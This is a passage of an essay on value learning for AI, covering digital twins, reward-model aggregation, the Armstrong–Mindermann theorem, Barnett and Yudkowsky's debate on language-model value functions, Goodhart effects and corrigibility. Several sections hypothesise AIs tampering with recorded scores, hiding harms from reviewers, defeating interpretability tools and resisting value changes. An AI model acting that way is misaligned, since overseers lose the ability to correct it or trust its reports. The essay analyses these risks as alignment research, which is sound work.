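In the framing experiment, the twins came close to the average effect but gave almost no information about who would respond more or less than average. In the sunk-cost experiment, they got the direction of the effect wrong. The median correlation was 0.028. These twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small, older model, but Wang and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5.4, on a study of political opinions. The newer models did better on some measures, but their predictions were not reliably useful as substitutes for people's answers.

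Digital twins also tend to differ from one another less than people do. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that people and their twins had similar average scores on a questionnaire about thinking styles, but the twins' scores consistently varied less.

The average judgment may be enough for Barnett's purposes, since his function doesn't have to reproduce each person's opinions. But a system granting the wish in the burning building has to know what one particular person wants for their mother.

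### Moral verdicts, unfamiliar cases and minorities

Language models often come very close to average moral judgments. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), three open models rated the morality of 68 sentences, and their ratings correlated with people's at 0.91 to 0.98. The study also found that some open models tended to give lower moral ratings to sentences with worse grammar, though grammar had almost no connection to people's moral ratings. Closed models did not show this effect.

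A model may also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reasons. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared five models with samples of 125 and 742 people on stories about whistleblowing. The models' moral judgments resembled people's, but the models attributed different motives to the characters. The story had only four versions, so matching people's verdicts was probably not very difficult. In a fifth version, different views of why someone acted could lead to different verdicts.

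Large language models also tend to overstate how much people agree. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes research based on the Moral Machine, a study of whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't save everyone. The models usually favoured the same groups as people, but with near certainty where people were divided. Their agreement with people also varied with the language of the question. The same survey paper describes Delphi, a model trained on 1.75 million moral judgments that came mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. Such a model may predict those workers' judgments well, but its accuracy for other people needs separate testing.

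How to interpret disagreement among raters depends on the instructions they were given. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, point out that OpenAI asked raters which summary was best but also told them in detail what a good summary was. Anthropic mostly let its crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. A dissenting choice may simply be a mistake if raters are applying a company's definition, but it may reflect a real difference in values if they are using their own judgment, and the Bradley-Terry loss does not distinguish between the two cases.

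Suppose 80 percent of raters choose response A over response B nine times in ten, and the other 20 percent choose B nine times in ten. A reward model that can't tell the two groups apart will learn that A is chosen 74 percent of the time, which is correct for raters as a whole. It will therefore score A higher, which matches the larger group's choices 90 percent of the time and the smaller group's 10 percent of the time. More data from the same mixture of raters would make the estimate more precise without improving the result for the smaller group. If developers then train a second model on that score, it learns to give A to everyone.

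## Why predicting behaviour does not settle what people want

Suppose a future model had none of these weaknesses and could predict every choice anyone would make. Its developers would still have to work out what people want, because people often fail to get what they want. Someone who loses at chess chose every move that led to the loss, but probably didn't want to lose. An observer who tries to infer the player's goal from the moves has to assume something about how well the player plays.

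Soares wrote in 2016 that extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy. A theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017; published at NeurIPS 2018) helps explain why. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what a person would do in every situation, so watching the person for longer would teach the observer nothing.

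They divide the person's behaviour into two parts. A reward function $R$ gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person values it. A planner $p$ turns those values into behaviour, and includes all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. If $\pi$ is the behaviour, then

$$\pi = p(R)$$

The observer knows $\pi$ and has to work out $p$ and $R$.

### Four explanations of the same choices

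Nora, an imaginary woman, drinks coffee rather than tea at breakfast and eats cake rather than fruit after dinner. When a friend asks whether she would like to eat less cake, she says yes. The table gives four explanations of her behaviour, with invented rewards.

| Explanation | How the planner chooses | Coffee / tea | Cake / fruit | Says yes / no | What an AI maximising this reward would serve |
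|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Highest reward | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.8 / 0.3 | 0.5 / 0.1 | Coffee and cake |
| Perverse | Lowest reward | −0.6 / −0.2 | −0.8 / −0.3 | −0.5 / −0.1 | Tea and fruit |
| Indifferent | From a list of what Nora does, ignoring reward | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Anything |
| Weak-willed | Highest reward, except that it always gives in to cake | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.3 / 0.8 | 0.5 / 0.1 | Coffee and fruit |

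All four explanations predict the same choices. Most people would probably call Nora weak-willed, but her behaviour fits the other explanations just as well. The perverse one sounds absurd, because it implies that she hates coffee and cake and always picks whatever she hates most. But no experiment could refute it, because the option with the highest value under $R$ always has the lowest value under $-R$. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answer is another action that the perverse explanation also predicts.

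Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem generalises the indifferent explanation. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces Nora's actual behaviour whatever the reward. Every such pair fits her behaviour perfectly, so her behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function.

Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. Doubling all of Nora's rewards wouldn't change what she prefers, but confusing $R$ with $-R$ could do great damage. Suppose an AI must serve either cake or fruit, and knows only that one is worth 1 to Nora and the other −1. If it picks cake, it may lose 2 units compared with the better choice. If it tosses a coin, its expected loss is 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result of this kind: whatever an AI does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

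### Why the simplest explanation need not be the sensible one

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that choosing the simplest theory that fits the evidence, as scientists usually do, doesn't solve the problem. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward together by their algorithmic complexity. Simplicity therefore may not rule out the stranger explanations of Nora.

To illustrate their argument, again with invented numbers, suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of Nora's behaviour is 1,000,000 bits long. Any planner and reward that fit her behaviour can be turned into a program that reproduces it by adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. If that instruction takes 100 bits, no pair that fits can be shorter than 999,900 bits. The indifferent explanation uses the million-bit program as its planner, with 100 extra bits that make it ignore any reward, and sets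 the reward to zero. It is therefore at most 200 bits longer than the shortest possible pair.

A sensible explanation also has to specify which of Nora's choices are mistakes and how bad each one is, which may take a lot of information. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's preferences would have to give the exact size of every such bias. Suppose this takes 10,000 bits on top of the behaviour itself. A standard simplicity rule halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit, so the indifferent explanation would get at least $2^{9900}$ times the weight of the sensible one.

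Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it. They point out that people disagree about which choices are irrational, and that the same person may give different answers when the questions come in a different order. Any verdict on Nora's mistakes therefore contains information about whoever made it. But the shortest program for her behaviour might already represent her real motives and weaknesses. A sensible explanation might then need few extra bits, though it would at best be as simple as the explanation that treats her as indifferent.

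Simplicity is no better at distinguishing an explanation from its mirror image, which reverses both the planner and the reward. The two differ in length by only a few bits, and which is shorter depends on whether the programming language makes it easier to write "take the highest" or "take the lowest". Someone could invent a language that gives the correct explanation a one-symbol name, but they would first have to know which explanation was correct. Armstrong and Mindermann limit their result to "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has defined satisfactorily.

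The argument also applies to physics, so it might seem to prove too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe as laws acting on a starting state. A "law" that ignores the starting state and lists the whole history would fit equally well and need not be much longer. Physicists can accept this because both versions give the same history. But if an AI acts on Nora's reward function, the dessert it gives her depends on which explanation it uses.

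### The missing model of human error

Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion in 2015, without the theorem. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, he imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and having to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the easy version because real developers have much less to work with, and he thinks even this version is far from solved.

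Predicting what people do is not enough when they want an AI to do better than they do. Suppose an AI learns from an expert doctor. A perfect model of her would reproduce all her diagnoses, including the wrong ones. To improve on her, the AI has to treat a missed tumour as a mistake and the patient's health as her goal. It can use a model of her errors to distinguish the behaviour it should copy from the behaviour it should discard, which is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair".

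Ordinary machine learning can't provide this model, because it works by making predictions more accurate. The rational and weak-willed explanations of Nora make identical predictions, so more data about her choices can't favour one over the other. Christiano also doubts that studying the brain would give a principled answer. He thinks the most likely answer to what the human brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, which isn't what researchers were looking for.

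Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour, but they describe different problems. Yudkowsky's is getting an AI to pursue human values even if it knows what they are. Christiano's is finding the right reward function, which developers would still have to do even if they could make an AI pursue any reward function they chose.

### Assumptions that could fill the gap

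Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumptions* for claims about what people value or how well they plan that observation alone can't establish. Developers already rely on such claims. They often assume that a person chooses option $c$ with a probability that depends on its value $U(c)$:

$$P(c) \propto e^{\beta U(c)}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks better options. With two options and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry rule used for reward models.

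Suppose Nora eats cake on nine nights out of ten. The formula fits if $\beta$ is 1 and cake is worth about 2.2 more to her than fruit. It fits equally well if $\beta$ is −1 and cake is worth about 2.2 less, because her choices determine only the product of $\beta$ and the difference in value. Developers exclude the second possibility by assuming that $\beta$ is positive, which is sensible but doesn't come from the data.

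It also isn't enough, because the formula treats all errors as random. If Nora gives in to cake nearly every night against her better judgment, the formula counts her weakness as a strong preference for cake.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues suggest assuming that people make rational use of limited time and mental effort. A habit, for example, may save the effort of making a new plan each time. On this view, choices that follow longer deliberation are better evidence of what a person wants, so Nora's considered answer to her friend might count for more than her choice of dessert. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this assumption may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found.

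Armstrong and Mindermann are less optimistic about the related idea of treating biases as efficient responses to the environments in which humans evolved. They say this would be extremely difficult to apply and would assume that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, an assumption they reject.

We could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only an unlikely hand could beat it, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Calling is rational in both cases, even though the two possible rewards are exact opposites.

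Her reasoning might show which explanation is right, because she would estimate her chances from the cards in one case and from Bob's behaviour in the other. But an observer would first have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob. Steven Byrnes raised this difficulty in a comment to Armstrong. He guessed that even a perfect model of the brain wouldn't help without another function that takes the model and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

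### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How much accuracy an AI needs depends on what people want it to do. Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes two extremes. An ambitious system learns what someone wants in the very long term. If that person died tomorrow, it could go on pursuing their goals, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. A narrow system learns more immediate aims, such as scheduling an appointment.

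Rohin Shah's *What is narrow value learning?* distinguishes narrow from ambitious systems slightly differently. A narrow system behaves as people want in a limited domain, possibly just by imitating them, and isn't expected to cope with new circumstances. An ambitious system has to judge situations that nobody has faced before and for which people may not yet have developed any criteria.

A simple model of human error is often good enough for narrow tasks. An AI that orders groceries can assume that Nora usually buys what she wants, and if that assumption is wrong, she may get a cake she partly regrets. Christiano thinks this approach can work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

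Even unlimited data might not be enough for ambitious value learning to identify a single set of values. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah imagines an observer who can put a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of their life so far, and watch what they do. A commenter objects that someone with different experiences becomes a different person with different values. Shah replies that anyone who accepts this has a very good reason to think no method could find the person's one true utility function. The commenter then suggests starting with the person's present values and asking how they want their life to go while they work out the rest.

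Shah points out that this proposal has its own model of error, in which people may be wrong in anything they do except when they say how they want their lives to go. The commenter admits to being "almost certainly" mistaken about that too. Shah thinks the result might still be close enough to produce a great future.

Christiano believed that researchers had dismissed narrow value learning too quickly. AI systems that understood people's short-term aims could help them think and plan, and people could then define a good outcome as one they would approve of after long deliberation. This seems a promising use of narrow systems, but it also assumes that long deliberation corrects more mistakes than it creates.

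### Whether language models have learned the missing assumptions

People routinely infer one another's preferences. If Nora says she wants to eat less cake and then has another slice, her friends will probably put it down to weak will, and they won't conclude that she hates cake and eats it out of perversity. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree on such judgments. Because their theorem applies to human observers too, they conclude that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations.

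Language models may have learned these assumptions from human writing, which often describes temptation, regret and people acting against their own interests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that these models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative concepts. The researchers would prefer, however, to combine this knowledge with a more structured model of how people decide.

This is probably the best practical reply to the theorem, but it doesn't refute it, because the model has learned how people explain one another's behaviour, and developers still have to assume that those explanations are mostly right. That assumption is reasonable for Nora and her cake, but weaker for biases that psychologists discovered only recently and for behaviour that cultures explain differently.

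The theorem also weakens Barnett's position less than it might seem to. The ordinary judgments that his function has to return are a kind of behaviour, so a good enough predictor can reproduce them. The difficulty arises only if someone treats those judgments as a complete account of what people want. In the burning building example, people's judgments are unlikely to differ much from what they want, but the difference could be large wherever most people make the same mistake.

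Recent experiments test parts of this reply. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a system that watches an imaginary agent move towards one of several restaurants, some of which may be closed. A language model suggests what the agent might prefer and what it would then do, and the system compares these predictions with the agent's actual moves. In the first study, the system drew appropriate conclusions about the agent's preferences. The second study compared several versions of the system with an exact statistical calculation. But any such calculation must assume how preferences and movements are connected. Success on this test would therefore show that a system can apply the usual assumption, but not that the assumption is true.

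In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models, including GPT-5 and Centaur, can stand in for people when there is no set goal. People gradually explored different goals and differed from one another, whereas most of the models either kept using a single solution or performed surprisingly badly. Different runs of the same model also varied little. These results are a reason not to let those models choose goals on people's behalf. They are weaker evidence about whether the models understand people's goals, because a model could choose differently from a person and still explain correctly why that person chose as they did.

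### Whether preferences are the right target

It is difficult to find the reward function behind a person's choices, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether people have one. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and that some values cannot be measured on a common scale.

One example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may be unable to say that either is better without thinking them equally good. If the two options were equally good, an extra €100 for moving would make moving better. If the person still can't decide, no single number for each option can represent their view, because adding to one of two equal numbers always makes it larger.

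Preferences also change. Someone may adapt to an oppressive situation or deliberately take up a new way of life, and the later preferences may not be better informed in any sense. An AI that serves whatever a person currently prefers could have a reason to change those preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

Shah has a partial answer to the claim that people have no true utility function. In a comment on *What is ambitious value learning?*, he says that if someone could rank every possible sequence of actions, they could pick the best and construct a utility function that favours it. A commenter replies that "best" is as obscure as "true". Both have a point, because a function like Shah's would exist given such a ranking, but his construction provides no way to make the ranking.

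Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their roles and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant would follow an ideal of good assistance. It would help Nora think through a hard choice without pretending to know which option is best, and it might refuse to harm someone else on her behalf. They say current training already works somewhat like this, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether it would improve their own lives.

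This makes the problem easier in one respect, since a good assistant doesn't need a complete ranking of possible futures. But the assistant still needs to understand people's mistakes. The authors accept that it must learn what each user prefers, so it will have to decide whether Nora's standing order for cake reflects what she wants. They also describe their arguments as relatively brief and not decisive.

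In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) claims more broadly that no method that optimises an AI towards a formal representation of human values can by itself keep the AI reliably aligned as it becomes more capable and meets new situations. One reason given is Hume's gap between what is and what ought to be. A person who picks one answer over another might be expressing a deep moral commitment or a passing whim, or might have misunderstood the question. Spizzirri says that more data about behaviour can't settle which.

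This part of the argument adds little to the formal result. Armstrong and Mindermann, whom Spizzirri doesn't cite, had already described their theorem as an instance of Hume's gap. Besides, whether Nora acted on a commitment or a whim is a question about her psychology. The gap between "is" and "ought" comes afterwards, because even if an AI knew exactly what she wanted, it wouldn't follow that the AI ought to help her get it, since she might want revenge. Spizzirri is right that data can't supply that step, but this doesn't contradict the theorem.

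Spizzirri also draws a stronger conclusion than Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" supports. Developers can supply the missing normative premise, for instance by deciding that an assistant should respect its users' considered wishes, and then use data to find out what those wishes are. They may choose a bad premise, but the gap doesn't show that every premise will fail. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions, combined with enough data, will let us infer what people want.

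Spizzirri's more distinctive argument is that AI can change what people's values mean. Developers might train a system to be "transparent" when everyone takes this to mean giving clear explanations. If the system later learns to give clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers, people need a distinction they didn't have before. This is a problem for any finite set of past judgments, but not for the complete record of behaviour that Armstrong and Mindermann assume, which would include how people respond to the new situation.

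Spizzirri would prefer AI systems to develop values through interaction, much as children do, so that this development replaces the missing normative premise. But facts about how a system developed also can't establish whether its values are good. Someone still has to judge that, and Spizzirri accepts that developers would have to choose the training conditions and the criteria for success.

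## Using a predictor of human judgments as an AI's objective

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett predicts that people will soon be able to ask a successor of GPT-4 whether an outcome is good or bad, and use its answers as a human value function. A developer could then, hypothetically, connect this function to a general-purpose maximiser and get a benevolent AI. The developer would still have to get the AI to care about the function, which Barnett thinks is easier than getting it to care about human values in all their detail.

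In the burning building example, a planning program could predict the outcome of each plan, describe it in words and send the description to the language model for a numerical rating. The program would then pick the plan with the highest expected rating. The model would rate "she walks out by the stairs with light burns" far above "an explosion throws her body into the street", although nobody has written a rule about burns or explosions. The goal takes only a few lines of code because the code calls the model.

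### An answer that people can read

Barnett distinguishes value identification from understanding because an AI that only understands human values might, like agent B, lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4 answers questions about human values, and people can compare its answers with their own.

A commenter in the 2024 thread thinks Barnett claims too much when he calls such a function transparent and legible. It would consist of hundreds of gigabytes of numbers that no one can interpret, so people could run it and read its verdicts but not see how it reaches them. That is enough when they can judge the case themselves. Otherwise, they have to trust that the model is still answering in the same way, and a more capable successor might have goals that give it a reason to answer differently. GPT-4's openness is therefore weak evidence about later models, and developers would have to check each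 new one.

Barnett asks only that an AI system tell good outcomes from bad ones as reliably as an average human, and he thinks it is unreasonable to demand more. In 2023 he offered to bet against anyone who doubted that AI systems would soon be able to do this. Yudkowsky has described a much higher target, coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Barnett considers this the best anyone could hope for if every part of alignment were solved, not the minimum needed to avoid extinction.

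Average human judgment is good enough for getting someone out of a fire, but it may not be for a powerful AI, which could turn exotic thought experiments into real decisions. One participant in the 2023 discussion imagines an option that is enormously valuable under one answer to such a thought experiment and nearly worthless under the other. For instance, if an AI could copy minds, it would matter a great deal whether a person survives as their copy. Most people have never needed a settled view on that question, so there may be no average judgment worth predicting.

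Asking the model what wiser people would say doesn't remove the difficulty. It could answer, but nobody has met these people or recorded what they think. Another participant points out that developers would just be hoping the model picks the intended meaning of a word like "smarter" in cases that have mostly never existed.

### Phoning a stranger

Bensinger objected that a short instruction to consult somebody proves very little. A few lines of code could also call a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good. Nobody thinks this solves part of the alignment problem, and he says that calling a moral philosopher or Paul Christiano wouldn't either. If GPT-4 is a reason for optimism, someone has to describe specifically how to use it to solve part of the problem.

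Commenters replied that the phone call fails for reasons that don't apply to a language model. The stranger is less intelligent than the AI asking for advice, knows little about the decision, can't take in all the details and is too slow to consult about everything. A language model built into the agent could use the agent's own knowledge, follow its reasoning and keep up with it. One commenter compared this to advice from a person who is as smart as you and plugged directly into your brain.

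Building the judge into the agent would make it better informed. A separate judge might be told only that the AI plans to build a factory, while a built-in one could use the agent's knowledge that the factory will poison a river. But people tested GPT-4 as a separate program that rates written descriptions. Its accuracy on their test questions may not carry over to a judge that works from the agent's internal knowledge, and people can't read that judge's inputs. If developers keep the judge separate, the agent has to write the descriptions, and it could leave out the river. Improving the judge's advice also doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it.

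A programmer's version of the objection, from the 2024 thread, is that the system would be at least as legible if every call to the language model were replaced with a call that asks humans for a rating. The model's main advantages are that it is cheap and fast, and that with randomness switched off it gives the same answer to the same question. These advantages are useful to a planner that compares a million plans, but they don't make up for poor ratings.

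Someone else suggested that the code might end up asking GPT what Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks is good. That instruction is about as short as an instruction to ask what humanity thinks is good, so an instruction can be short and easy to write even if it names the wrong judge.

### Who controls the score

Yudkowsky objects that nobody can connect an abstract function to an AI, because something physical has to carry out the function. Suppose a person does this by pressing a button to show approval. An AI that experiments to find out what "really" controls the button will discover that it can drug the person, or build a robot to seize the button. A language model has the same weakness, since it runs on a computer that an AI could break into.

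How much this matters depends on what the AI has come to care about. The scores below are invented.

| Plan | Rating the function gives the plan beforehand | Score the computer records afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lead the woman out by the stairs | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Leave her inside, break into the computer and set the score to 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

An AI that chooses plans by how the function rates them beforehand takes the stairs, because the function rates the break-in very badly. An AI that maximizes the recorded score breaks in to tamper with it. As long as tampering is impossible, the two AIs behave the same way and get the same scores in training. A programmer who writes a planner by hand can choose the first design, but a developer who trains a network on recorded scores can't be sure which design will result.

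Barnett replied that Yudkowsky was assuming the failure of methods such as Christiano's iterated amplification and distillation, in which a person works with several copies of an AI to judge questions that would be too hard for the person alone. Developers train a new AI to imitate the whole team, then repeat the process with copies of the new AI. The supervising team is supposed to improve along with the AI it supervises.

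Barnett expects supervisors to stay in control almost all the time. He argues that evaluating work tends to be easier than producing it, and that tools with no goals of their own can help people evaluate and monitor an AI. Yudkowsky said he had many disagreements with such proposals, but that they appeared years after his essay on wishes and were irrelevant to its point. Barnett answered that he had mentioned them only because Yudkowsky seemed to be asking which methods he had in mind. Neither tested the premise that evaluating is easier.

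The premise is true of some tasks. Anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to confirm that they make 8,633, whereas finding those two factors takes many attempts. The premise holds less well for checking a plan for hidden harm, because the reviewer has to rule out every serious harm, while a dishonest planner needs to hide only one. A security flaw in a long program may take far longer to find than to insert. Supervisors could reject every plan they don't fully understand, but would then lose much of the benefit of an AI that plans better than they do.

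A commenter who had discussed these questions inside OpenAI wrote that AI systems had always seemed likely to predict people's ratings well, long before becoming catastrophically dangerous. The commenter still worried, mainly about AIs that propose actions too clever for people to understand and AIs that behave well until they can get away with behaving badly.

### Searching for the function's mistakes

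Extremal Goodhart is a danger even for a function that is accurate about almost everything, because some of its highest scores may be mistakes. Suppose one plan in a million is bad but scores above every good plan. Someone who checks ten plans at random has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one of these bad plans, but a planner that examines ten million and picks the highest-scoring one has a 99.995 percent chance of choosing a bad plan.

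A second judge would help if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. Both would then overrate only one plan in a trillion, and the chance of finding such a plan among ten million would fall to about 1 in 100,000. But language models trained on much the same text probably share many of their mistakes. Limiting the search may be more reliable. A quantilizer that picks at random from the best tenth of ordinary plans would choose an overrated one at most once in 100,000 picks. So Barnett's standard of accuracy may be adequate for an AI that searches weakly and far too low for one that searches hard.

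In a separate LessWrong discussion, one participant said that every powerful agent trained by reinforcement they could think of would search for inputs that fool its own value function. Another replied that an agent's planner isn't its adversary, and that an agent able to reflect at all on how it makes plans has no reason to use its planner to fool itself. Similarly, a person who wants to be healthy doesn't look for the doctor most likely to misread a scan.

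The reply is convincing for an agent that cares about what the function is supposed to measure. But Barnett suggests that an AI need only care about the function itself, and for such an AI, a plan that the function overrates is the best plan rather than a mistake. To see it as a mistake, the AI would have to treat the function as fallible evidence of what people value. Developers would need to give it that goal, which is more complicated than a function call.

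A participant in the 2023 discussion proposes looking for the mistakes in advance. Some predictions are safe to test, such as how people will answer questions written by humans, but it isn't safe to test how people would respond to arguments from a superhuman AI. The participant suggests searching for two programs that both pass every safe test but make different predictions about a case that can't be safely tested. If such pairs are easy to find, the tests don't determine the function well enough. Failing to find any would be reassuring only if the search was thorough, and an AI that conducted the search might not report everything it found.

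### Corrigibility instead of moral judgment

Yudkowsky also thinks a model of human moral judgment is the wrong target. In 2023 he wrote that no sane approach would use a language model's predictions of moral talk to control a superintelligence that rules the galaxy. He would rather give an AI values like corrigibility, low impact and "soft optimization", which means not pushing a goal to its extreme.

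The Astral Codex Ten essay *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* describes corrigibility as a tendency for AIs to let humans change their values. A corrigible AI would let people replace its value function when they found a fault in it. An AI that simply maximised the function would have the same reason to stop them as Gandhi would have to refuse a pill that made him want to kill people.

Yudkowsky argues that language models haven't learned these values from their training data, because humans don't hold them. A commenter replied that people do write about them, and that corrigibility mostly elaborates on the instruction to keep doing what certain people say. The commenter seems right about the general idea, which a model can learn from essays, as it learns about other things nobody has done.

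Human judgments about the details of corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, are harder to predict. Suppose an AI lets its developers change its values but first gives them a brilliant argument for leaving those values alone. Ordinary people have no long record of judging whether that counts as accepting correction, so a predictor has little data to learn from. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution*, a 2026 LessWrong post, says researchers thought that even specifying corrigibility would need more theoretical progress.

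### Using the understanding before it is dangerous

The strongest argument for Barnett's side is about when an AI acquires a concept of human values. One commenter contrasts two pictures of how people might build a very capable AI. In the older picture, they assemble it from parts that reason well but contain no information about human values, and it learns what humans value later, while running. It has no concept of human values for the programmers to refer to when they write its goal, and by the time it does, it may be too powerful to change. Bensinger's "seed" AI is of this kind. In the newer picture, the parts already contain the concept while the system is weak enough to retrain, so developers can refer to it when they set the goal.

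This gives developers an opportunity, but they still need a way to use it. Bensinger asked how AI's skill with language would help if superintelligence were, say, eight years away. Someone suggested making AI systems write out their reasoning in text that people can read. Bensinger answered that MIRI had pursued a similar idea in its Visible Thoughts Project, but he doubted that this and a few other easy ideas would solve a major part of the problem. Yudkowsky sees the possibility as a small reason for hope and the opacity of deep learning as a much larger reason against it.

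Herd (2024), in *Goals selected from learned knowledge*, proposes letting a network learn by any method until it has robust concepts, then pausing training and choosing one of those concepts as the network's goal. The usual approach is to reward examples of good behaviour and rely on the network to form the right goal from them.

He compares this to explaining kindness to an alien. A person could show the alien many scenes of people helping one another, but it might conclude that the person meant something like charity, and think less of it. If the person could read the alien's mind fairly well, they could signal "that!" whenever it thought about kindness. A shared language would help even more.

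Herd groups together three existing proposals. The first comes from Steven Byrnes and the second from another alignment researcher, John Wentworth.

| Proposal | Kind of AI | How people would set its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for mediocre alignment | An agent with a "critic", a part that learns to predict reward | Get it to think about the intended goal, then change the critic so that this thought predicts high reward |
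| Retarget the search | A network that has developed its own internal search for ways to reach a goal | Locate the search and direct it at the intended concept |
| Natural language alignment | An agent built around a language model | State the goal in words and review the agent's written reasoning |

One reader worries that an agent can understand a concept without being motivated by it. A boy may know from his mother that hitting his friends is bad, but care only because he is attached to her. Herd answers that parents can only suggest goals to a child, whereas developers could edit the connections that make a concept motivating. That answers the worry for Byrnes's plan, but not for natural language alignment, where the goal is a sentence in the agent's instructions. The agent will pursue that goal only if the language model's training has already disposed it to follow its instructions.

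For the same reason, Herd goes too far when he says that these approaches remove the problem of inner alignment. Editing a network is difficult in its own way, because developers have to find the right concept inside it. A commenter estimates that experiments in steering models through their internal concepts succeed about 70 percent of the time on unfamiliar behaviour. Herd agrees that nobody can yet do this safely. He expects developers to get several attempts while the AI is still below human level, but accepts that a deceptive system could defeat them if their tools for reading it aren't good enough. A concept's meaning may also change if the network keeps learning.

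Ordinary training on human feedback may already select from concepts a model has learned. When a reader pointed this out, Herd agreed and said the resulting goal would be a poor one, something like "do things people like in these contexts". His approach differs mainly in that people choose the concept deliberately and try to check that they have found it.

Herd's own choice is closer to Yudkowsky's corrigibility than to Barnett's function. He wouldn't trust the language models of early 2024 to understand "human flourishing" in every context, but he thought they understood the goal of making sure that a particular team could shut them down for adjustments. He favours an AI whose main goal is "Do what I mean, and check with me". This requires less moral knowledge from the model because people can correct it as they go, but it also gives a great deal of power to whoever the AI checks with.

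### Written constitutions

AI companies already use a model's grasp of moral language to train it. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model judges answers against a list of written principles, and developers use its judgments in place of some human ones for training. The model might be told to choose the more honest answer without being given a definition of honesty, so its existing concept of honesty helps to determine which behaviour training rewards. This is close to what Barnett has in mind, though the model rates answers rather than the state of the world. Herd considers it only a partial example of his own approach, because the principles still affect the model through reinforcement learning, which may instil some other goal that earns the same reward.

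*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Joe Carlsmith, one of the two lead authors, has questioned the argument that value is fragile, and several Claude models contributed to the document. Askell and colleagues write that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes what Claude does.

In their acknowledgements, Askell and colleagues thank the people who train Claude "to understand and reflect" the constitution's vision. Understanding the vision is epistemic specification, and preference specification should produce behaviour that reflects it, although a model with other goals might behave the same way during training. A well-written document can help a great deal with understanding, but preference specification depends on how developers train the model. Anyone can read the constitution,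 so it is far more legible than a reward model's parameters, but Claude's interpretation of it is still encoded in Claude's own parameters.

Much of the discussion on LessWrong concerns whether Claude should let people correct it. One reader says the constitution mixes up corrigibility with a vaguer idea of "broad safety". Another sees a conflict between Anthropic's wish for Claude to accept correction and its fear of what bad actors could do with a perfectly corrigible AI. Those bad actors might include a future Anthropic, if its mission drifted or a government seized the company.

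Safety researchers worry when an AI resists having its values changed, and they would also worry if anyone could easily turn it evil. Astral Codex Ten responds to a critic who thinks they have arranged to be right whatever happens. Both dangers are real, because an AI that always protects its values will protect the mistaken ones too, and an AI that never does will serve whoever controls its training. Anthropic's compromise reduces both dangers but eliminates neither.

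The compromise also creates difficult cases. A third reader imagines Claude refusing something because the constitution absolutely forbids it to produce child sexual abuse material, and can't tell whether Claude would be applying the rule correctly. This reader doesn't expect the case to matter much, because people could avoid using Claude where the rule causes trouble, but worries more that a model that refuses correction on principle in one situation may accept it less readily in others. Clearer wording might settle the original case, but only experiments on trained models can show whether this happens.

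## Whether a good model of the world makes human values easy to point to

Barnett's function call is short because it refers to a model that has learned a great deal about people. Conditional algorithmic complexity takes such a model into account. Let $V$ be a complete description of human values and $W$ a model of the world, such as a trained language model. The algorithmic complexity $K(V)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $V$ from scratch, and the conditional complexity $K(V \mid W)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $V$ given $W$ as input.

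A shared dictionary has a similar effect. Sending someone a definition of "mercy" takes a sentence or two, but if both people own the same dictionary of 500,000 words, 19 bits are enough to say which entry to read. The dictionary itself is still long. In general,

$$K(V) \le K(W) + K(V \mid W) + c$$

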